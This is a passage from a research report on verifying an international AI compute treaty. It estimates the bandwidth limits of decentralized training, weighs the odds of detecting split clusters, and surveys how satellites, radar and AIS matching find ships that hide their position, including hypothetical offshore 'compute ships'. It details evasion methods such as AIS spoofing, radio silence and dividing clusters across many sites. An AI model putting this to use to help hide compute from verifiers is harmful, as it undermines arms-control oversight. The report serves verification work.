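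Lidin and colleagues report that the sites exchanged updates for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so they spent 94.5% of the time on training. They give speed limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, but an exchange at those speeds would take much longer than 70 seconds. At the stated compression, each update is about 2 gigabytes and would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading 19 others would take another ten minutes. If the stated limits are right, communication would have taken nearly 40% of the time. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster.

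Other evidence is patchier. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) links in July 2025, but its press release doesn't give the amount of training text, and the company has since begun retraining the model publicly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of Decoupled DiLoCo with a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that the startup Pluralis spread a smaller training run over thousands of chips of different types.

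NVIDIA instead kept two large data centers synchronized while training a 340-billion-parameter model across them. The sites were 1,000 kilometers apart, and training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Link speed per site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet, varied | 82% of time spent computing |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Several | Internet, varied | 24% on MMLU, about the same as guessing |
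| DiLoCoX (company claim) | 107 billion | Not stated | 1 Gbit/s | No released model to test |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | Quality matched a single data center |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 0.11 Gbit/s up, 0.5 down (disputable) | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis | 8 billion | Thousands of chips | Not stated | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | 340 billion | 2 | Not stated | Over 96% of single-site speed |

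Splitting training across sites can make it less efficient even when the chips stay busy. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the owner needs 1.5 times as much to train the same model. If the compute needed rises 1.5 times with each further eightfold increase in sites, ten sites need 1.6 times as much as one, 100 need 2.5 times and 10,000 need six times. Nobody has confirmed that pattern for so many sites, and Google's newer method showed no clear penalty at eight sites.

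At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks a frontier-scale run over the internet is technically feasible. It doubts that volunteers and startups will gather enough chips for one this decade, but a state that had kept back 100,000 chips would already have enough.

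### How long an exchange takes

The minimum time to send one update follows from a simple formula:

exchange time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter, is 4 × 10^12 bits. Sending it takes 67 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. An update for it at the same precision would take about three hours at 1 Gbit/s.

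The size of the model depends on which limit the owner wants to break. Developers often aim for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that rule, a run of 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion parameters, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would train one with nearly a trillion. The table gives the time to send one update in one direction. Satellite services for ships typically upload at tens of Mbit/s and download several times faster, so we assume an upload speed of 25 Mbit/s. We also assume that a courier can deliver a disk within a day.

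| Link | 90 billion parameters, 4 bits | 90 billion, 0.22 bits | 1 trillion, 4 bits | 1 trillion, 0.22 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast port fiber, 10 Gbit/s | 36 seconds | 2 seconds | 7 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Ordinary port fiber, 1 Gbit/s | 6 minutes | 20 seconds | 67 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Slow line, 100 Mbit/s | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 11 hours | 36 minutes |
| Satellite upload, 25 Mbit/s | 4 hours | 13 minutes | 44 hours | 2.4 hours |
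| Disk by courier | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

How long a site can wait between exchanges depends on how fast it trains. A site with 100 H100-equivalents that processed as much text per step as a Covenant-72B site would take five or six seconds per step on the smaller model. A site with 1,000 would take about the same time on the larger model. At that speed, the 30 steps between exchanges in Covenant-72B would take about three minutes, the 100 in INTELLECT-1 about ten minutes, and the 500 in the original DiLoCo about 50 minutes. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes each step faster without making the update smaller, so sites training them need faster links.

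Port fiber therefore allows regular exchanges, at least with strong compression. A satellite link is marginal for the smaller model and too slow for the larger one, unless the owner uses many terminals or a much faster service. Satellite signal delay hardly matters when an exchange takes minutes.

A disk can carry far more data than any update needs, since the trillion-parameter update would take up only half a terabyte at 4 bits. But with one delivery a day, each site would train for around 15,000 steps between exchanges, seven times the longest gap that Douillard and colleagues tested. A month-long run would have only about 29 exchanges, compared with 128 in their main experiment. Disks are therefore a plausible way to deliver training text or a finished model, but not to synchronize sites during pretraining.

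Ten containers of 100 H100-equivalents each could probably work as one cluster. Each would need just over three minutes to send its own update and download the other nine, at 0.22 bits per parameter and 1 Gbit/s. Exchanging updates after every half hour of computing would take up about a tenth of the total time. With Epoch AI's penalty for ten sites, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about seven weeks instead of one month.

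Training would be harder on five of Panthalassa's planned 200 kW buoys, because each would need 13 minutes to upload its compressed update by satellite. It could train for about 300 steps in that time. A gap of 300 steps between exchanges is within the range Douillard and colleagues tested, but far longer than the gap in Covenant-72B. The run might finish in about six weeks, though nobody has shown that compression this strong works with exchanges this infrequent.

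Downloads become the bottleneck as the number of sites grows. If 100 sites trained a trillion-parameter model, each would need six hours to download the other 99 sites' compressed updates at 1 Gbit/s. A central server could instead send each site one combined update at 4 bits per parameter, which would take 67 minutes. *SPICE* (2026) has each site exchange small parts of its update with several others rather than all of them, which limits the loss of quality as sites are added.

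Dedicated fiber avoids most of these compromises. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 American sites that exchange full gradients at every step. The run would need 4,800 kilometers of fiber carrying 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

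Companies are already working to link separate data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes SemiAnalysis's founder as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to link distant sites. But new fiber for a hidden cluster would leave permits, contracts and construction work that a verifier could find.

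### What each site has to hold

In DiLoCo and most of its successors, every site needs enough memory for the whole model, its gradients and the optimizer state. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives a total of 16 bytes per parameter. A 90-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 H100s, and a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. These figures exclude the working memory for calculations.

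This limits how finely an owner can divide a frontier-scale run. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a container with 100 H100s to have no distinctive exterior, but its chips' memory could not hold a trillion-parameter model. Storing some of the records in ordinary server memory, as Covenant-72B's sites did, would help, but moving the data back and forth takes time.

An owner can also split the model itself, for example by giving each site some of its layers. As models get larger, the data passing between layers grows more slowly than the computation, so this method suits large models better than small ones. Pluralis has compressed that data by up to 100 times and trained a model of 8 billion parameters. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) instead makes each site responsible for some of the model's "experts", parts that handle only some tokens. It trained a 2-billion-parameter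 model on 16 separate chips with 48 gigabytes each.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) splits long documents too, giving each chip part of a 132,000-token text. Training on 300 Mbit/s links was more than 20 times slower than on a 100 Gbit/s network, but compression removed almost all of the difference.

These experiments used models at least a hundred times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Splitting layers or documents across sites also requires the sites to communicate during every training step, so a ship that lost its connection could stop the whole run.

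### Work that tolerates slow links

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is the hardest stage to split. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, is easier. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts (called rollouts), and training makes the successful ones more likely. Separate sites can generate the rollouts and send them as text to the site that updates the model.

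The sites can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. INTELLECT-2, the largest such run that Epoch AI found, used rollouts from more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating rollouts did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

The table compares the main kinds of work for a trillion-parameter model. It assumes one byte per parameter for running the model, which is enough for many current systems.

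| Work | Minimum memory | What a site exchanges | Suitable links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16 TB (200 H100s) | Large updates both ways, every few minutes to an hour | Fiber |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 1 TB (13 H100s) | New parameters in, text out | Fiber, or satellite with delays |
| Synthetic training data | 1 TB (13 H100s) | Text out, at any time | Any, including disks |
| Answering users | 1 TB (13 H100s) | Short texts both ways, within seconds | Any except disks |

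A site generating 100,000 tokens of text a second would upload only about 2 Mbit/s. Reinforcement learning is harder because the site also has to download new parameters as the model is updated. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take over two hours to download at 1 Gbit/s and nearly a day at 100 Mbit/s, though sending only the changes would be faster. Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, avoids this problem because the model writing it doesn't have to change.

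Several sites can together run a model for users even if each site is too small to hold it. BigScience's *Petals* splits models across volunteers' machines and generates up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. This is fast enough for a chat but far too slow to produce training data in bulk.

These differences matter more as developers spend more of their compute on such work. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10 GW cluster to go to synthetic data and rollouts instead of pretraining. A state could also skip pretraining by starting from a published model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's parameters fill the memory of about 35 H100s, so a container with 100 H100s could generate rollouts with it, even though training it would take at least 560.

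A hundred H100-equivalents would reach the draft treaty's lower threshold for further training, 10^23 FLOP, in a month. However, Prime Intellect trained the larger successor to its INTELLECT-2 model at a single site, so splitting training across sites is still less convenient even where it is possible.

### Do more sites make hiding easier?

Splitting a cluster into small sites defeats detection methods that depend on a site's size, and each site has few potential whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore says that verifiers must rule out large decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers.

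But each site also needs a power supply, deliveries, repairs and someone who knows what is inside. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The sites also have to exchange updates. Encryption hides an update's content but not its size or timing, so a network operator might notice several addresses sending similar amounts of data at the same times. At sea, each satellite upload is a radio transmission that a verifier can try to locate.

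A simple calculation shows how the risk adds up. If a verifier has the same chance p of finding each of n sites during a run, and the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of finding each site | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Splitting reduces the owner's risk only if each small site is much harder to find than a single large one. If a verifier had a 90% chance of finding one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, dividing it among 100 sites would lower the overall risk only if the chance of finding each was below 2.3%. With 1,000 sites, it would have to be below 0.23%.

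Longer training runs also make discovery more likely. Suppose each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of being discovered each month. If splitting the work makes a one-month run take 2.5 months, as Epoch AI's pattern implies, the chance that a verifier finds at least one site during the run rises from 63% to about 92%.

In practice, discoveries would be correlated. Sites that share a supplier, a design or a central server have the same weaknesses, so a verifier might find many of them or none. For a given average chance of finding each site, correlation makes the verifier less likely to find any, but makes one discovery more likely to lead to the rest. An informant who knows the whole network could reveal every site at once.

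Finding one site also might not stop the training. If a verifier seized one of 100 containers, the other 99 could continue with 1% less computing power. The discovery would prove that the state had broken the agreement, but to stop the training, the verifier would still have to find most of the other containers before the run finished.

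## How ships that hide their position are found

A compute ship could operate hundreds of kilometers from the nearest inspector. To search for one, a verifier could borrow the methods that fisheries officers use to look for illegal fishing boats and governments use to look for tankers carrying sanctioned oil. Analysts compare the positions that ships broadcast with the ships that satellites and radar detect, and investigate any ship that was detected but wasn't broadcasting.

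### What AIS broadcasts

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, requires most large ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS). According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rule covers ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more not on international voyages, and passenger ships of any size. The ship that Mitsui and Kinetics plan to convert is 9,731 gross tonnage, far above both limits.

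The rule has two large gaps. It exempts fishing vessels (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*), and the underlying convention exempts warships and other ships that a government uses for non-commercial purposes. A state that ran its own compute ship could therefore leave its AIS transmitter off without breaking the AIS rules.

The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course, speed and heading. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) also lists draught (how deep the hull sits in the water), hazardous cargo and destination. The position normally comes from a satellite-navigation receiver, but the crew types in the destination and draught. According to *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026), large ships report every 2 to 10 seconds under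 way and every three minutes at anchor. Shore stations pick up these signals within a few tens of kilometers, and satellites do so farther out.

### How a ship disappears from AIS

A crew can switch the transponder off. Marine Log quotes older IMO guidelines that let a ship's master do this if broadcasting might endanger the ship, for example near pirates, as long as the master records the reason in the logbook. A switched-off transponder is therefore grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

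A falsified signal is harder to notice because the false track looks normal. AIS has no strong check on who is transmitting, and anyone can buy the equipment, as the trade body British Marine explains. A ship can broadcast a false position or another ship's identity. Grimm and colleagues describe a Malaysian-flagged tanker that investigators caught in July 2023 using a false position to hide transfers of Iranian oil. In late 2024, the Finnish Coast Guard reported tankers that had disguised their visits to Russian ports in the same way.

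A jammer can drown out the AIS radio channels or the satellite-navigation signals that supply the position. Every ship in the area may then vanish from AIS tracking or appear in the wrong place, so an innocent crew can broadcast a false position without knowing it.

Some ships broadcast their position correctly but still don't appear in public data. Satellites have trouble separating signals in crowded coastal waters, and governments can restrict the data from receivers on their shores. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the term "not publicly tracked" for such ships, which doesn't imply that they are hiding.

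The IMO adopted new technical standards in December 2024, partly to make tampering harder. All 27 EU states and several shipping organizations then asked the IMO to revise the guidelines for crews, according to its *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026). HKSOA's *MSC submission on AIS data standardisation* (2026) proposes that crews choose ports from a list and enter draught in a fixed format. This would make honest entries easier for computers to compare, but a crew could still choose the wrong port.

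### Radar satellites

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send microwave pulses toward the sea at an angle and record the echoes. They combine echoes from many points along their orbit to make an image as detailed as one from a much longer antenna. Calm water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, while a ship's steel sides and deck send much of it back. The ship shows up as a bright spot by day or night, even through cloud.

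The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites take images in strips about 250 km wide with a resolution of about 20 meters. Each satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so a pair can cover a coast about every six days. Paolo and colleagues detected around 80% of ships between 25 and 50 meters long. For longer ships, they report a rate of over 90% in their main text and over 95% in their methods section. Detection rates fall steeply below 25 meters, and they missed most vessels under 15 meters.

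A 120-meter compute ship is well above these limits. If it stayed in one place for a 29-day training run, a pair of satellites would image it about five times. But the ship would be only about six resolution cells long in each image, too few to show what kind of ship it is. Panthalassa's buoys are harder to detect because they float upright, and the Ocean 3 is only 8 meters wide.

Canada's RADARSAT-2 has a ship-detection mode that covers strips more than 400 km wide, with pixels of about 40 meters. Kroodsma and colleagues found that it detected only about 20% of 20-meter vessels but over 90% of 60-meter ones. Rough seas hide small vessels by making the background brighter. Ships are also easier to detect side-on than end-on, because the hull reflects more of the radar signal.

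### Cameras, radio receivers and aircraft

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Europe's two Sentinel-2 satellites together pass over each place every five days and resolve 10 meters, enough to detect a ship a few tens of meters long. Commercial satellites can resolve about half a meter, enough to show deck machinery and containers. Their images are usually only 10 to 20 km wide, so an analyst has to already know roughly where the ship is.

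Radio-frequency (RF) geolocation depends on what a ship transmits. Satellites detect signals from its navigation radar and radios, and differences in the signals' arrival time or frequency are used to locate the source. Even a small boat is detectable if its transmitter is strong enough. The French company UnseenLabs claims accuracy of about 1 km in good conditions, coverage of up to 300,000 square kilometers per pass and a revisit time of about three hours, according to Grimm and colleagues.

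This method cannot find a ship that transmits nothing. Sailing without radar at night or in fog is dangerous, but a moored compute ship could switch its radar off. If it exchanged training updates by satellite, it would still have to transmit, although a narrow beam aimed at the sky is harder to intercept than the signal from a rotating radar.

The VIIRS instrument, described earlier as a way to look for warm water, also has a low-light channel that can detect ships' lamps. It covers a strip about 3,000 km wide each night and works best on fishing boats that attract squid with powerful lamps. A cargo ship's lights are much weaker, the crew can turn them off, and cloud or moonlight can hide them. VIIRS pixels are also far larger than any ship, so even a clear detection gives almost no information about the ship's size.

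Coastal radar also sends out pulses and records the echoes, but it updates its picture about every two seconds. Grimm and colleagues note that heavy traffic near ports can cause interference and mistaken identifications. The curve of the Earth limits its range:

range in km ≈ 4.1 × (√antenna height + √ship height), with heights in meters

A radar antenna mounted 50 meters above the water can detect a ship that rises 25 meters above the water from about 50 km away. Some states have over-the-horizon radars that reach much farther but with less precision.

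A patrol aircraft flying at 3,000 meters can in principle detect the same ship at about 245 km. The crew can then fly closer to photograph the deck or read the name on the hull. But few countries have many such aircraft, and each can patrol for only hours at a time.

| Method | Smallest ship | Coverage | Frequency | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR, Sentinel-1 | About 15 m; reliable from 50 m | 250 km strip | 6–12 days | Rough sea, ice, crowded anchorages |
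| SAR, RADARSAT-2 | About 20 m; reliable from 60 m | Over 400 km strip | On request | Rough sea, coarse image |
| Optical, Sentinel-2 | A few tens of meters | About 290 km strip | 5 days | Night, cloud |
| RF geolocation | Any with a strong transmitter | Up to 300,000 km² per pass | About 3 hours | Radio silence |
| Night lights | Depends on lamps | 3,000 km strip | Nightly | Cloud, moonlight, lights off |
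| Coastal radar | Small boats at short range | About 50 km for a large ship | About 2 seconds | Horizon, interference |
| Patrol aircraft | Small boats at short range | About 245 km to each side for a large ship | While on patrol | Few aircraft, distance from base |

### Matching detections to broadcasts

A satellite image may contain hundreds of ships, most of them broadcasting normally. Global Fishing Watch, an American nonprofit whose researchers led both the 2022 and 2024 studies, developed a way to remove those ships from the search. The 2024 version works as follows:

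1. Software compares each pixel in a SAR image with a surrounding ring of sea. It flags the pixel if it is much brighter than the ring's average, by 14 to 24 standard deviations depending on the satellite and date. A neural network then discards false detections and estimates each object's length.
2. The software removes objects that appear in the same place in image after image. To map oil platforms and wind turbines, it also takes each pixel's median brightness over six months, which keeps fixed structures and erases passing ships.
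3. For each broadcasting ship, the software estimates where it was when the satellite took the image. It draws on 1,296 probability maps, built from about 10 billion past AIS positions, for different types of ship, speeds and times since the last signal.
4. It scores every possible pairing of a ship with a detection. The score is higher if the ship was likely to be at that spot and if its known length fits the image. The software accepts the best pair, removes both from the list and repeats.
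5. The detections left over, or whose best score is too low, are the possible dark vessels.

The hardest choice is the minimum score for accepting a match. Kroodsma and colleagues derive a rule for it:

p × d > s × d + f

Here p is the probability per square kilometer that the broadcasting ship was at that spot, d is the probability that radar would detect it, s is the density of silent ships in the area, and f is the density of false detections. Analysts should accept the match only if the broadcasting ship is a more likely explanation than a silent ship or a false detection.

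In the Indian Ocean images, p had to exceed about 2.7 per 100,000 square kilometers for a detection to match a ship. A ship traveling at up to 14 knots that last broadcast an hour ago could be anywhere within 26 km, an area of about 2,100 square kilometers. If every spot is equally likely, p is about 47 per 100,000, so a detection in that area is a good match. After seven and a half hours, the area grows to nearly 120,000 square kilometers and p falls to about 0.8 per 100,000, so the match fails. A ship that broadcasts only occasionally can therefore look dark even if every signal it sends is accurate.

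Size can help analysts sort the remaining ships. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes software for estimating a ship's type and tonnage from radar, so that analysts can check whether AIS rules apply to the ship.

### Where false matches come from

A silent ship can escape notice by staying close to one that broadcasts its position. If the radar detects only one of them, the software may match the silent ship to its neighbor's track. Detection is less reliable when ships are within a kilometer of each other, and a compute ship and a powership moored side by side might appear as a single bright spot.

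The opposite error is to mistake a ship that is broadcasting its position for a dark one. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) warns against treating every unmatched radar detection as a dark vessel, and lists timing differences and objects near the shore among the causes of false labels. Cars can also cause them, because SAR works out position partly from motion. A car moving at over 100 km per hour on a coastal highway can appear more than a kilometer away, in the water. Paolo and colleagues removed about 1% of their detections for this reason and another 0.5% that were probably radar "ghosts" of bright objects.

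AIS data also contain signals that don't come from ships. In their two study areas, Kroodsma and colleagues found 911 transponders on fishing gear but only 203 ships broadcasting. They removed the gear before matching. In the open ocean, nine of their likely matches (2%) remained ambiguous.

If a ship broadcasts a false position, radar may detect it where there is no broadcast track and detect nothing where the track says it should be. One missing detection doesn't prove deception, though. RADARSAT-2 failed to detect four of the 46 ships longer than 62 meters that were almost certainly in its images. If such misses were independent, a large ship broadcasting its true position would be missed twice in a row less than 1% of the time.

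RF detections are harder to match because they don't include the ship's length or identity, and several signals may come from the same ship. Grimm and colleagues tested matching methods on cases where several ships were plausible. A simple method based on how close each track was in space and time was correct 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version of their more complex model. These results are probably optimistic because the team used only cargo ships with clean tracks and, without access to real RF data, created artificial detections by adding random errors to AIS positions.

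### How much shipping is untracked

A 2024 *Nature* study by Paolo and colleagues gives the best overall picture of how common untracked ships are. It compared 23.1 million ship detections in SAR images of coastal waters, taken from 2017 to 2021, with 53 billion AIS positions. On average, about 63,300 vessels were present at any moment.

Between 72 and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels, mainly transport and energy vessels. The ranges come from different assumptions about the mix of vessels. A neural network separated fishing vessels from others with about 90% accuracy, using vessel length and location because radar images rarely show fishing gear.

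The lower share is more relevant to compute ships, but it overstates how many ships hide deliberately. Asia accounted for 65% of detected transport and energy vessels and most of the untracked ones. Many of those untracked vessels were in waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so they may have been broadcasting. On every other continent, fewer than 20% of transport and energy vessels were untracked.

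About 30,000 untracked vessels were present at any moment, and 63 to 77% of them were fishing vessels. That leaves roughly 7,000 to 11,000 others. Many were probably tugs, supply boats and other small craft, but a verifier would still need a way to narrow them down before sending anyone to look.

The images covered just over 15% of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. The team excluded water within 1 km of the shore, where rocks and piers cause false detections. The Stockton barge, the Yokohama pier and Samsung's planned berth in Texas would all fall in that zone. The step that removes fixed structures also removes ships anchored for a long time. A compute barge moored for several months might therefore appear on the map of offshore structures instead of the map of ships. A verifier would have to search both maps and look for new, undeclared structures.

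Later work with Global Fishing Watch data suggests that untracked fishing is still common. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of the coastal marine protected areas studied from 2022 to 2024, and 67% of the vessels detected were untracked. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* reports that this share was about the same outside protected areas.

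*Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (2025) found an average of just one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers in strictly protected waters, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. Both this finding and the first study's can be true, because the first study counted areas with any fishing over three years, while this one measured how many vessels were present when a satellite passed. Fishing can occur in many areas over three years even if few vessels are there on any given day. A verifier can search waters with few vessels more easily, because each unexplained detection stands out more.

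### Near the coast and in the open ocean

A ship near the coast is within reach of more sensors. Radar satellites image coasts regularly, shore stations receive AIS signals, and patrol aircraft can reach the area quickly. But coastal waters also have more traffic, so the analyst's main difficulty is deciding which of many detections deserve attention.

In the open ocean, matching detected ships to broadcasts is easier, but images are scarce because Sentinel-1 doesn't routinely cover most of it. Kroodsma and colleagues ordered 24 RADARSAT-2 images of two remote fishing grounds, one in the Indian Ocean and one in the Pacific. They detected 493 vessels, 102 of which did not match a broadcasting ship. Vessels that weren't broadcasting accounted for about 35% of longline fishing (fishing with long lines of baited hooks) in the Indian Ocean area and about 10% in the Pacific area. Almost all of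 the non-broadcasting vessels in the Indian Ocean area were shorter than 60 meters, so a 120-meter ship that wasn't broadcasting would have been unusual there.

The team calculates that about 70 such images a week could cover half of the world's longline fishing on the high seas. This few would be enough because the boats gather where the fish are. A compute ship could be anywhere in the ocean, which covers about 361 million square kilometers. If each image covers 400 by 400 kilometers, one complete survey takes more than 2,200 images. Repeating it every week would take over 30 times as many images as the fishing plan, and a ship could still move between images.

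If the ship transmitted, RF satellites could narrow the search to an area for a radar satellite to image, and an optical satellite or aircraft could then take a closer look. A compute ship that drifted in radio silence far from shipping lanes would be much harder to find this way, although any supply ship would also have to find it.

### The test from sanctions-evading tankers

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with unclear owners to get around Western sanctions on its oil. These tankers are a useful test because they are large and their owners have strong reasons to hide them. A Ukrainian government register listed 1,404 of them in May 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU naval operation boards Arabian Sea Russian shadow fleet ship* (2026). The EU had sanctioned nearly 700 by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force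 boards vessel in Indian Ocean*.

Authorities evidently know where many of these tankers are. Hirado.hu's *Szabadon engedték a francia hatóságok a feltartóztatott orosz tankerhajót* (2025) reports that French officials count 10 to 15 passing Brittany every day. But navies often release the tankers they stop.

| Tanker | What was known beforehand | Where and when forces boarded it | What happened next |
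|---|---|---|---|
| Boracay | EU sanctions; earlier flags and names | Off France, September 2025 | Left after about six days; captain summoned to court |
| Smyrtos | Loading port and declared destination | English Channel, June 2026 | Taken to an anchorage for inspection |
| Midag | Loading date, US sanctions, false flag | Mediterranean, November 2026 | Continued its voyage |
| Soufia 1 | Sanctions since December 2024 | Arabian Sea, December 2026 | Carrying no oil; continued its voyage |

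Analysts can learn a lot about a ship from AIS alone, as the tanker Midag shows. According to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026), it docked at the Russian oil terminal of Kozmino on May 6, 2026. The next morning its reported draught rose from 6 to 14.7 meters, a sign that it had taken on cargo. The United States sanctioned it on May 19 for carrying Iranian oil, and in July it was renamed from Midas and began falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe. It then spent 14 weeks almost continuously off Sri Lanka before sailing through the Suez Canal. It was still broadcasting for most of that time, so outsiders could follow it.

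Other cases depended on a broader mix of information. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) reports that a Poseidon patrol aircraft supported the boarding of the Smyrtos nine days after the ship left the Russian port of Ust-Luga. The Straits Times reports that officers in the Soufia 1 case acted on information from partner agencies and the shipping industry. Neither account says a satellite search discovered the ship.

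These cases don't show how long a silent tanker can stay hidden. PortNews' *EU expands Russian shadow fleet crackdown with first Indian Ocean tanker boarding* (2026) reports that the EU sanctioned the Soufia 1 almost two years before a naval force under EU command boarded it. But trackers may have known the ship's position for much of that time. Tankers that nobody has found also don't appear in news reports, so the published cases make detection look easier than it is.

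Few of the known ships face any action at sea. Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that European states seized more than a dozen suspected shadow-fleet tankers in 2026. That is about 1% of the ships on the Ukrainian register. Because the register already names the ships, the low share reflects legal and political limits on boarding more than limits on satellite detection.

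A compute ship would probably be harder to trace than a tanker. A tanker has to visit an oil terminal, then a buyer's port or another ship, and investigators can watch those places. A compute ship could carry enough fuel for a month-long run and send its results out as data. But it couldn't hide among hundreds of similar ships, because few compute ships exist.

### Position, identity and cargo

The tanker cases also show that after finding a ship, investigators must still identify it and determine what it carries. Radar can show that a hull about 120 meters long is at a certain place, and AIS or a photograph may then show which ship it is. None of these directly shows what is inside.

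Identification is easier if the ship has been tracked before. Its name and flag can change, as the Midag's did, but its IMO number is meant to stay with the hull for life. Analysts can also compare photographs of the hull and deck with older ones. Grimm and colleagues note that features of a radio signal can help analysts recognize a transmitter they have detected before, although these features don't reveal which ship carries it. A state that built a compute ship in secret could avoid leaving most of these records.

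A ship's cargo is the hardest thing to establish. A change in draught shows that a ship has taken on weight, but the crew enters the figure themselves, and servers can weigh the same as ordinary freight. Thermal images might show that a ship is giving off more heat than its engines should. Someone usually has to board the ship to confirm what is inside, and even that may not be enough if the inspection has a narrower purpose. The forces that boarded the Midag confirmed that its flag was false, but two days later its cargo was still not publicly known.

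## Whether a compute ship would stand out among ordinary shipping

Radar can't show what is inside a hull, so an analyst would have to recognize a compute ship by how it looks and behaves. Nobody is known to have operated a large one with its own power supply, so analysts have to base any profile on similar vessels and companies' plans.

### What a compute ship would look like

| Feature | 10 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW | Basis |
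|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | Barge, 90 by 20 m | Ship, 120 by 21 m | Car carrier of about 200 m, or two 120 m ships | Inferred from the Stockton barge and Mitsui's plans |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 58 days | 29 days | Calculated |
| Fuel deliveries | Every 7 weeks | Every 7 weeks | Every 3 weeks | Calculated from tank sizes on real powerships |
| Time to send out a model after a month's training | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days | Calculated for a 25 Mbit/s satellite link |

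The table assumes that each H100-equivalent draws 1 kW. It also assumes that the smallest vessel carries 2,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and the others carry 10,000 tonnes. The Stockton barge has its backup generators on land, so a 10 MW barge that generated its own electricity would have to be larger than the table shows or have a power vessel alongside.

A compute ship would probably stay in one place for weeks, since moving burns fuel and shakes the equipment. But ordinary ships also wait for long periods, as the tanker Midag did when it spent 14 weeks off Sri Lanka. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ban threshold, would take only three days at 10 MW and seven hours at 100 MW, too short for the stop to look odd.

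The crew would not stand out much either. Powerships have berths for 20 to 80 people, and an ordinary cargo ship carries about 20. Assuming the crew changed every two or three months, a month-long run would need no crew change. Data traffic is also a weak clue. Someone could load the training text in port and carry the finished model off on a disk, so the ship might send almost no data during the run.

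The conversion is easier to notice. Mitsui and Kinetics expect their conversion to take a year, according to The Maritime Executive, while routine shipyard maintenance usually takes weeks. Satellite images could show a ship that stays in a yard much longer than usual and comes out with new exhausts and water intakes. Satellites would be less useful if a state used its own covered yards. China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the ship tonnage completed in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), and one of those countries would be a leading party to the draft treaty.

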